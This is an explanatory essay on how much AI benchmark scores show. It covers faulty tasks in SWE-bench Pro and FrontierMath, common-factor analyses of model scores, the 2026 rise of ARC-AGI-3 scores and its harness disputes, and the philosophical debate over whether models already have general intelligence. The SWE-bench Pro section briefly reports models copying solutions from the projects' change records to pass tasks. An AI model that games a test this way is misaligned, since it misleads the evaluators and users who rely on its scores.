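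OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these, with a researcher making the final judgement, and this process found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

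Some tasks in SWE-bench Pro were too easy because their hidden tests checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. The earlier audit was unlikely to find such cases because it looked only at tasks that a model often failed. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks had rejected all correct work, no model could have scored above 70%, so models must have passed many of the broken tasks. Lenient tests, lucky guesses and copying could each account for some of these passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

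FrontierMath had more errors than either, though mathematics should be easier to mark. The research organisation Epoch AI created it with more than 60 mathematicians. Its problems can take a specialist hours or days, and a program checks each answer. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson introduced the benchmark in *FrontierMath* (2024), after a second review of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review with AI assistance had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

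Human reviewers found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which left 338. The 12 June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models kept roughly the same ranking on the corrected set but that all scores rose, so the flawed answer key had understated the models' ability. The old version could still be used to tell which model was best at mathematics, but not how good that model was. Threshold claims are about the level of ability, so such errors matter to them even when the ranking doesn't change.

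| Benchmark | Original tasks | Tasks reviewed in detail | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 that o3 often failed | 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 public | 286 that a filter flagged | About 30% of the 731 |
| FrontierMath | 350 | Flagged problems from the whole set | 42% of the 350 |

Experts had reviewed SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath before publication. A low error rate in an early review is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is sound, especially if the tasks are so hard that reviewers can miss the same mistakes the task writers missed.

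### The g factor in human testing

Faulty tasks affect what a score shows about one kind of work. Inferring a general ability from that score requires evidence about how different abilities are correlated. Psychologists have studied this in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The correlations between tests are all positive, a pattern researchers call the positive manifold.

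Factor analysis is a family of methods for describing such a pattern with fewer numbers. A closely related method, principal component analysis, combines the tests into a single weighted score that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation, r, and there are K tests, this combined score accounts for the following share of the variation:

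share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

If five tests are unrelated, the correlation between each pair (r) is 0, and one combined score accounts for 20% of the variation in results, no more than a single test would. The share rises to 60% if r is 0.5 and to 92% if r is 0.9. In human testing, the combined score usually accounts for 40–60% of the variation. Psychologists call this score the general factor, or g, and it also predicts school results and performance at work.

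Researchers disagree about what g is. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical summary of the correlations between test scores, from psychological g, a single mental capacity that would cause those correlations. g could be only a summary, like a price index, which summarises the prices of thousands of goods but doesn't cause them. Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that tests correlate because each one draws on many small mental processes, some of which it shares with other tests. On his account, the correlations are real, but no single general capacity causes them.

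### The common factor in model scores

Krakauer, who works at the Santa Fe Institute, treated AI models like people taking a set of mental tests. He collected published scores for 39 models, from 2019 to December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Only 42% of the possible scores existed, because developers rarely run new models on old benchmarks and can't easily run old models on new ones. Eight benchmarks had enough overlap to compare in pairs, and all 28 correlations were positive, averaging 0.82.

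Krakauer had scores for 19 models on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One common factor accounted for 90% of the variation. That share is far larger than in people, but much of it comes from comparing old models with new ones. Similarly, vocabulary and arithmetic scores would correlate very strongly in a group of children aged five to fifteen, because both improve with age. Krakauer therefore estimated how each benchmark's scores rose with release date and removed that trend. The average correlation fell to 0.71 and the common factor's share to 77%, which is also what the formula gives for five tests with that correlation.

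The "fall" in Krakauer's title is the drop in the share of variation that the common factor accounted for, from 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among seven released in the following six months. He thinks that developers first followed the same recipe, building larger models with more data, and then began to specialise. He concludes that AI is developing towards a greater diversity of skills and not towards AGI.

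The evidence for a common factor is much better than the evidence for its decline. Krakauer shuffled the scores 10,000 times to see how strong a factor chance alone would produce, and the real factor was clearly stronger in both periods. A second factor, which would support his specialisation explanation, never passed this test. Seven models are also very few for measuring a change. Saturation could also explain the decline, since the average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. When models bunch together near the top of a benchmark, chance accounts for more of the remaining differences between them, and correlations weaken.

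After subtracting the common factor, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, which he takes as a sign that improving at one skill makes a model worse at another. But the subtraction itself produces most of that pattern. His five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the common factor, so each model's five leftovers must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above its expected level on one benchmark has to be below it elsewhere. With five benchmarks, this pushes the average correlation to about −0.25 even if there is no trade-off between skills, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The subtraction doesn't determine which benchmarks remain positively correlated, so it is more informative that competition mathematics was still correlated with graduate science, and school mathematics with programming.

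Larger samples support the basic finding. Krakauer cites Ilić and Gignac's study of 591 models, in which a common factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses 156 models on ten benchmarks, puts the figure at 75%, and concludes that many popular benchmarks measure much the same thing. If so, doing well on all ten is closer to passing one test than ten, as in the example of the leaked tests.

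Researchers disagree about what the factor represents. Ilić and Gignac prefer to call it general achievement, because the benchmarks reward acquired knowledge more than reasoning about new problems. Kearns analyzed a large set of scores from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor mostly tracked a model's size (the number of its adjustable values). He argues that earlier studies had rediscovered a fact about how developers built the models. His finding means that a strong common factor isn't independent evidence of general ability. The factor could still reflect such an ability, because larger models may really be more able, and Kearns's own method assumes that size contributes to ability.

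A general factor in model scores reflects differences between models rather than their level of ability, so it does not measure how near AI is to AGI. If every model scored below every adult on every test, but the better models were better at everything, the factor would be very strong even though no model was close to human. If every model got full marks, there would be no differences to analyse and therefore no factor, although the models might be extremely capable.

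The factor can help predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on similar ones. Kearns found that his estimates worked better on unfamiliar benchmarks than those of an earlier method. Such predictions are less reliable for abilities that the benchmarks leave out, such as long-term memory storage, on which GPT-5 scored zero. Epoch AI introduced EBR-bench in the 8 July 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*. It uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems improve with experience, and early results suggest that they struggle to do so.

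### What makes a score stronger evidence

A score is stronger evidence of an ability when a system without that ability would be less likely to get that score. The most direct way to achieve this is to use tasks whose answers nobody could have leaked. Epoch AI has assembled 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, so there is no answer key to memorise. A model has to write its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The remaining risk is that a problem was mistranslated into Lean, so that the model proves a slightly different statement. Of the 68 translations, 50 come from an existing Google project, and AI produced the other 18.

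Keeping tasks private is easier, and OpenAI now recommends it, but secrecy makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. FrontierMath has published only 12 of its problems, and its errors lasted for a year and a half. A private benchmark therefore needs reviewers who don't work for its makers.

It also matters who runs the test. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and, according to Besiroglu and colleagues, owned 300 of the original questions. It could see all of them and all but 50 of the solutions. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained a model on them, but its score on the 50 questions with withheld solutions would be better evidence than its score on the rest. An independent tester can also check that a developer reported its result accurately and that the result didn't depend on an unusual harness. The harness can make a large difference, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. In *Evaluating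 AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety reproduced the score that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. That confirmation was useful, but both organisations had used the same flawed tasks.

Tests that work in different ways are less likely to share a flaw. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest part of the corrected FrontierMath, where a program checks the final answer. The same month, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best model got six or seven of the ten research-level problems in First Proof basically right. The problems differ, so the lower score doesn't contradict the higher one. Together, the two results are better evidence of advanced mathematical ability than results from two tests that check only the final answer, and they suggest that this ability still had clear gaps in June.

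Agreeing on a pass mark beforehand and publishing the failures also guards against lucky passes. If a system has a 10% chance of passing any one test by luck, a developer who runs 20 independent tests and reports only the best has an 88% chance of getting at least one pass to report. The plan should therefore also fix the harness and the number of attempts. Adding forecasts makes the test more demanding. Someone who thinks a model has general ability and a sceptic could each predict its scores on five kinds of task it has never attempted, and the results would then count against one of them.

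Success in real work avoids many of the problems of artificial tasks but has problems of its own. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics papers posted online in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April. In 6% of the papers, the mathematicians credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. The mathematicians had a reason to use whatever worked, and there was no answer key. But some of the increase may reflect a greater willingness to mention AI, and people chose the problems and decided which results to publish. To judge what the system could do alone, a researcher would have to record how often it went wrong and how much of the work people did.

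## A worked case: ARC-AGI-3 from March to November 2026

ARC-AGI-3 has several of the features that make a score stronger evidence. Most of its games are private, its makers tested people as well as machines, and they published a scoring rule before any model did well. The best models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark on 25 March 2026, and on 17 November the foundation listed a model at 100%.

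### Games without instructions

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few controls, such as keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. In a game called cd82, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint, and players have to work out that the aim is to copy a pattern in the top left corner. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and nothing moves until the player acts, so general knowledge and quick reflexes help little.

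*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) names four abilities that the games test: exploring, modelling how the game works, setting a goal, and planning and carrying out the actions that reach it.

A model can have one of these abilities without the others. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 playing cd82 in the spring. By its sixth action, the model had identified what both keys did, but it never combined them to copy the pattern, and it scored zero. In another game, it cleared the first level with a wrong theory of what clicking did. The theory failed on the second level, and the model never recovered.

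ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. The 25 public ones show people what the benchmark is like, 55 "semi-private" ones are for testing companies' models over the internet, and 55 are for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. To show how little a public score means, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human moves.

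### The scoring rule

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs as well as on whether it finishes. For each level, ARC Prize divides the human baseline, h, by the number of actions the model took, a, and squares the result:

S = min(1.15, h ÷ a)²

A model that takes as many actions as the baseline gets 100% for the level, one that takes twice as many gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%. Thinking doesn't count as an action. The limit of 1.15 stops a lucky shortcut on one level from dominating the result. According to the paper's text, a level score cannot exceed 115%, but the printed formula applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%.

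Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the fifth, for a total of 15. If a model matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth, and never finishes the fifth, it scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or 47%. A game's score also cannot exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight, so the discrepancy in the limit makes little difference. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

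To save money, ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the baseline on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because such a level would earn at most 4%. But a model stopped on the second level also cannot attempt the third, fourth and fifth, so the rule may lower the score of a model that starts slowly by more than that.

### Three figures for human performance

ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, and nobody had seen it before. Two of the three figures cited for human performance come from these sessions, and OpenAI calculated the third from the published records.

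The best-known figure is the 100% human score in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026): "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The 100% means that at least two people finished each game. ARC Prize revised or dropped any game that fewer than two people could finish, so the figure follows from how it chose the games. Most individuals did much worse. A table of the public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* shows that all ten players finished the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 finished another. Its rows add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%.

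The second figure, the baseline in the formula, is the median number of actions among the people who completed a level. It excludes anyone who gave up on the level. A machine that scores 100% has therefore equalled a typical successful player, who is better at the game than a typical player.

The third is an estimate of the score an average tester would get under the same rule. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts it at 48%, based on the records of public games. That figure is believable, since 42% of attempts ended in a complete solution and the rest got partial credit, although OpenAI benefits from a low human score.

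A forum user called momom2 described the contrast between 100% and under 1% as "basically p-hacking", a term for choosing data or methods until they give the desired result. This is a fair criticism of the slogan, because the 100% is the share of games that somebody finished, while the figure under 1% is an efficiency score. But the best models' scores of half a percent or less were still very poor against an average of 48%.

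### The scores in order

The best results come from different harnesses, so the table gives the harness for each.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
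| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | Not stated |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not stated |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Not stated |

The last four rows come from ARC Prize's *Results* page, which doesn't label the harness. Its entry for GPT-6 is 99.95%, which matches Astra's Provider Adapter result, so the later figures probably come from similar harnesses. Those figures don't show that models have improved on Astra's 62.7% under the Standard harness.

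By November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored so close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-3 that the benchmark was hardly useful for comparing them, though it still separated them from weaker models. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the older ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Doing well on the older puzzles, which show worked examples and ask for the rule, evidently doesn't guarantee success in ARC-AGI-3's games, which a player has to explore.

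OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares Astra's score of 99.9% with 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra ran in a different harness. Hacker News user intenex quoted an OpenAI estimate that Sol would score around 30% in that harness. With both models in the same harness, the improvement from Sol to Astra is therefore either from 7.8% to 62.7% or from about 30% to 99.9%. Both gains are very large, but smaller than the launch post's 7.8% to 99.9%.

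### How the two harnesses work

Before each move, a model writes private reasoning and then a short reply that contains its action. The Standard harness passes the replies on to later moves but discards the private reasoning, so the model can use its earlier thinking only if it put notes in its replies. OpenAI found in July that the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

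The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer built for long tasks. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. It also uses compaction, which replaces the older parts of a conversation with a summary when the conversation gets too long. When OpenAI turned on both features for Sol, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

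ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much private reasoning the model does.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. If so, some of the low scores reflect the harness discarding private reasoning more than the limits of the model's ability.

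### Which harness measures the model

ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies because it gives every model the same interface. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. At the launch, it said official scores would use no harness, meaning no software designed for these games. It worried that scores would otherwise reflect the engineers' intelligence instead of the model's. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game but stayed at 0% on another game.

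OpenAI responds that its models learn to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and that its products retain that reasoning. Discarding it therefore tests the model in a setup that ordinary users rarely encounter. Human testers also remembered their earlier thoughts, which weakens ARC Prize's claim that people and machines played under the same conditions.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* disagrees, arguing that an assembled system scored 99.9%, whereas OpenAI sells a model. But it concedes that any developer can use the same features. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the benchmark's designer, François Chollet, accepts settings that weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that all customers can use, but rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. He admits that different settings for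 different companies could make comparisons unfair, but considers this acceptable if testers report settings and costs.

Chollet's distinction is more useful for judging threshold claims. A player's memory of its own reasoning contains no information about the rules of a new game, so the 99.9% result is fair evidence of what Astra can learn when it has its normal memory. The Standard result is better for ranking companies, although The Decoder reports a dispute over whether Claude's interface had features that the one used for OpenAI's models lacked.

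ARC Prize also let Astra write and run its own programs in a third harness, PRO-LONG. For a maze with guards, Astra wrote three programs: one to find routes, one to handle combat and one to predict the guards' patrols. Human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

People also see the grid as a picture, while a model in these harnesses reads it as text. The designers wanted to test reasoning, not perception, and they took the 97.1% with the Duke harness as proof that the text format wasn't holding models back. But that harness let the model analyse the grids with Python programs, which may have made up for poor perception. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines success in these games. If so, the low scores in the spring partly measured perception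 rather than reasoning. The system in that paper ran offline on a single graphics processor for at most nine hours and scored 16.53 on the competition's hidden games, far below the leading companies' models, which had no such limits.

### Actions and costs

At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Its notes suggest how it did this. It recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had found and its next steps in its own compact code, with entries such as an instruction to extend one mechanism and then retract another. The models that ARC Prize studied in the spring had often mistaken a new game for one they knew, such as Tetris or Breakout.

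The comparison favours the machine in one respect. Astra could think for as long as it liked before each action, while people had 90 minutes for a series of games and earned $5 for each one they finished, however many actions they took, so it was often sensible for them to try a key just to see what happened. The result therefore shows that Astra learns from very few actions, but it is less informative about how quickly or cheaply Astra learns.

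People cost less than Astra. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempt, plus the bonus. Astra was about 27 times as expensive per attempt, but it solved nearly every game it tried. If people finish 42% of games, as they did in the public set, each game they solve costs about $35 in fees, which makes Astra about ten times as expensive per solved game. The private games are harder, so the true difference is probably smaller. ARC Prize also estimates that electricity equivalent to a player's brain activity would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game, but a commercial price for AI covers far more than electricity.

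Whether Astra reached human level in September depends on which people it is compared with. With its usual memory, it did better than the typical successful player. In the Standard harness, it did worse than that player but probably better than the average tester. It scored 62.7% on the private games, while OpenAI's figure of 48% for the average tester comes from the public games, which are easier.

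### A prediction that failed

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines. It thought even a model able to finish a game would need to explore much more than a person. The scoring rule fits this expectation, since squaring the ratio heavily penalizes wasted actions. But the leading models either failed to understand a game or, once they did, played it about as efficiently as people.

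This failed prediction is stronger evidence than the 99.9% alone. People who doubted that machines could learn efficiently had helped to choose the measure, and the result could easily have supported their view. A system that only tried things until something worked would have been very unlikely to beat the baseline on 96% of levels.

However, a system that had practised on thousands of similar games might have done so. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's number for each colour in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the colour code. OpenAI says the changes to Astra's harness did not target ARC-AGI-3, but that statement covers two harness settings, not the model's training. The private games differ from the public ones, which makes such practice less useful but doesn't rule it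 out. A new set of games from designers who had no part in the first would be a good check.

Astra's large gain on ARC-AGI-3 came with little change on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's launch post lists Astra at 61.2 on the index and Sol at 60.9. If ARC-AGI-3 measured general ability as a whole, we would expect such a large improvement to raise the index by more than 0.3 points. Astra seems to have improved greatly at learning unfamiliar interactive tasks, and much less at many of the things other benchmarks test.

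### Whether the goalpost moved

To a critic, ARC Prize's refusal to call Astra AGI looks like the AI effect. The foundation built a test of progress towards AGI, Astra passed it, and co-founder Mike Knoop then wrote that the evidence was still lacking.

ARC Prize replies that it said at launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. Its technical paper supports this. In April, when the best score was still 0.5%, the paper called the gap between AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target" that would need new benchmarks. Saturation would also fall short of ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which covers every skill a person can learn, not only games.

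ARC Prize also changed its rules in the machines' favour. In April it replaced its original baseline, the second-best player on each level, with the median player, which raised scores by about half a percentage point. In September it added the Provider Adapter results, which raised Astra's score by 37 points. Both changes suggest that ARC Prize was not determined to deny machines a success.

ARC Prize's publicity is harder to defend. In April it released the human data with the words "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Readers could reasonably conclude that AGI would be here once the gap it showed had closed. That gap has now closed, so ARC Prize can no longer cite it as proof that AGI is absent, and has to point to something else that people can learn and Astra can't. Its current reason for withholding the verdict, that the games are closed worlds, is a good one, but it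 doesn't identify a human skill that Astra has failed to learn.

The next benchmark could still raise the standard that machines must meet. ARC Prize is considering how to test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. Until now it has used only tasks that untrained members of the public can do, and few of those people could improve an AI system. A new benchmark will continue to test for human-level learning if ARC Prize keeps this rule, but if it drops the rule, a machine could fail the benchmark and still learn as well as most people. Forrester accuses Gary Marcus of raising the standard in a similar way, saying that several of his ten requirements for AGI seem closer to superintelligence.

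### Chollet's forecast

Chollet did change his mind about the speed of progress. In February 2026 he expected models to saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, and said that scores would rise fast if the big laboratories targeted it. After Astra's result he wrote that this had happened "about 2x faster than I anticipated" and that the speed of progress would surprise many people. Participants in the discussion with intenex reproduced his post. By treating the benchmark as saturated, he was accepting the Provider Adapter result, since a score of 62.7% leaves plenty of room for improvement.

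A six-month error in one forecast is weak evidence about progress in general, as some participants in the discussion said. Chollet's original condition also makes the error hard to interpret. If OpenAI trained Astra on similar games, the early success partly confirms his warning about targeting. If it didn't, he underestimated how quickly models would learn to handle unfamiliar tasks.

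## The argument that general intelligence is already here, and the replies

Astra's success with unfamiliar games strengthened a case that four academics had made in *Nature* seven months before its release. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argued that the language models of the time already had general intelligence by reasonable standards. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

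1. Humans have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, or a mind that works like a human one.
3. We attribute general intelligence to other people because it best explains what they say and do. We don't look inside their heads.
4. What current language models say and do supports the same inference, on more evidence than we usually ask of a person.
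5. Therefore current language models have general intelligence.

The argument starts from a common informal definition of general intelligence: a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Such a system needs breadth (abilities in many fields) and depth (strong performance within those fields). Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three increasingly demanding tiers of evidence.

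| Tier | What a system has to do | Verdict on models in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Read, write and hold an adequate conversation | Met |
| Expert | Win gold medals at academic olympiads, solve PhD-level problems in several fields, and show competent creative and practical reasoning | Met |
| Superhuman | Make revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not required, since few humans do |

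### Whether general intelligence is one thing

Some researchers doubt that even people have anything properly called general intelligence. Chen and colleagues mention this view but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, takes it more seriously. It describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so that the answer to the *Nature* article's title question is yes in one sense and no in another. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) also rejects the idea that general intelligence is a single capacity, but keeps the term for the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments.

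The premise about humans holds even if general intelligence is a collection of abilities, because people clearly have most of them. The inference about machines becomes harder, because each ability then needs its own evidence. If general intelligence were a single capacity, a model's gold medal in mathematics would be some evidence that it could also manage a building site.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in new situations, and that people with commercial motives have weakened it to mean high scores on known tasks. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition, which does stress success across many environments but has no pass mark, so it can't show that today's models fall short of an original standard. The definition in the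 *Nature* article is demanding, since it covers "almost all cognitive tasks". A better objection is that high scores in some fields don't show that a system meets that definition.

Readers may also misunderstand the conclusion. *Turing cycles* points out that the article moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which many people use for something close to superintelligence. Chen and colleagues distinguish AGI from superintelligence, but someone who reads that AGI has arrived may still picture a robot from *Star Wars*.

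The premise that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or universal mastery is hard to dispute, because no person has either. In the discussion under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a reader objects that the comparison with people is lopsided. Chen and colleagues excuse a model from matching the best physicist because no individual masters every field, yet the model has far more data, memory and energy than any individual. The reader compares this to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, measuring its path against a bird's, and announcing that people have achieved flight. Chen and colleagues reply that speed and efficiency are not part of intelligence. That seems right, but the model's extra resources still make its results weaker evidence of intelligence, just as an exam mark shows less about a student's ability if the textbook was open.

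### Inferring intelligence from behaviour

When a new colleague solves problems, explains her solutions and answers follow-up questions, we conclude that she is intelligent. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the explanation that best accounts for what we have seen. Chen and colleagues think fairness requires us to judge machines the same way.

On Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin replies that inferring intelligence from behaviour has to take account of everything we know, including where the behaviour came from. He compares it to judging fruit by a quick look. If wax apples look exactly like real ones, a customer can trust the look in a shop where 1 apple in 1,000 is wax, but not in a prop-maker's workshop where 900 in 1,000 are. Developers train language models on human writing, so humanlike sentences are weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than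 in a stranger.

Maudlin's point mainly weakens the lowest tier, adequate conversation. A suspicious tester can set a problem that nobody has written about, just as a suspicious customer can bite the apple. Imitation explains small talk quite well, but it poorly explains a correct answer to a truly new problem.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) claims that text prediction by statistical optimisation is already a sufficient explanation for language models, and that we have no such explanation for people. He would accept that a system was AGI only if the known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

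No machine that runs on ordinary physical causes could meet that condition. A complete neuroscience would account for human behaviour in the same way, and people would still be intelligent. Two explanations of the same behaviour can also both be correct. The arithmetic inside a chess program accounts for every move it makes, but "it moved the rook to prevent checkmate" is still true and more useful to its opponent. Knowing how developers trained a model is also different from knowing what the training produced. Bergen concedes, in Johnson's article, that "we do not understand why we were successful."

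Critics who call models "stochastic parrots" offer a more testable explanation. They think models only recombine patterns from their training data and must therefore fail on truly new problems. Some put this in statistical terms, saying that models can interpolate between known cases but cannot extrapolate beyond them. One contributor to Leiter Reports expects a model to be able to produce a work by the Beatles in the style of the composer Anton Webern, but never an original "Eleanor Rigby".

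Another contributor answers that the distinction doesn't hold for systems this complex. With two measurements per case, such as height and weight, most new cases fall within the range of a thousand examples, but with thousands of measurements, almost every new case falls outside that range in some respect. Nearly everything a network does with new material therefore counts as extrapolation. The same contributor cites studies of models' internal workings, some of which found "induction heads", parts of a network that detect a repeated pattern in the prompt and continue it, even when the pattern is new.

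The parrot objection still clearly predicts that models will do poorly on new problems, and at first this looked right. A month after the *Nature* article, the best models scored almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3. Even if the test conditions partly explain those scores, the models Chen and colleagues were writing about had trouble with unfamiliar tasks. Astra's results in September undercut much of this evidence, so the case for general intelligence is considerably stronger now than when Chen and colleagues made it.

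Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then sort new ones. This didn't show that pigeons could reason flexibly about anything else. In a recent experiment, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to stay confident.

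The pigeon example is a good warning against inferring many abilities from one, though a model's successes cover far more than one. The news experiment is a stronger objection, but it undermines the paper's own claim that similar behaviour gives no insight into the process behind it, because the researchers found the difference by looking at behaviour more closely. If a later model became less confident when the evidence was poor, this objection would lose its support.

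### Searle's room and Block's machine

Other objections would remain whatever a machine did. The best known comes from the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined a man in a room with a rulebook. The man knows no Chinese. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the reply the rulebook prescribes, and passes it back. The rulebook is so good that the people outside think they are writing to a native speaker, but the man doesn't understand a word of the conversation.

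Searle concluded from this that running a program is not enough to have a mind. A computer program handles symbols by their form, which he called syntax, while a mind also grasps what they mean, which he called semantics. He took the man in the room to show that syntax is not enough for semantics.

A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and that he would then be the whole system but still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say the man's own report doesn't settle this, since a process in his head might understand things he has no access to. The two sides have no agreed test for such understanding.

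Chen and colleagues don't answer Searle directly. When critics object that language models lack a model of the world, they reply that having one requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances differed. The philosopher Ali Hasan notes on Daily Nous that this conflicts with Searle's argument. By following the rulebook, the man could answer "What happens if I drop this glass?" in perfect Chinese without knowing that anyone had mentioned a glass.

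In 1981 Ned Block, another philosopher, described an even simpler machine, which stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. When someone types a sentence, it finds a stored conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. The machine would pass a typed test of that length, but it only looks things up. Maudlin's imaginary table of answers is a version of it.

Nobody could build such a machine. Conversations of only 50 words, drawn from a list of 10,000, allow 10²⁰⁰ different sequences. If one sequence in 10⁵⁰ made sense, the machine would have to store 10¹⁵⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's example shows that intelligent behaviour doesn't logically guarantee intelligence, but it is a much weaker objection to an inference to the best explanation, because simple lookup can't explain the intelligent behaviour of any machine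 that exists. A language model is far too small to store an answer to everything people might ask, so it has to work out most answers in some way.

Maudlin responds that the size of the table is irrelevant. He says that once we know an unintelligent system could produce the behaviour, how small such a system could be is an open question, and he takes language models as proof that it can be fairly small. But they are proof of this only if they are unintelligent, which is what is in dispute.

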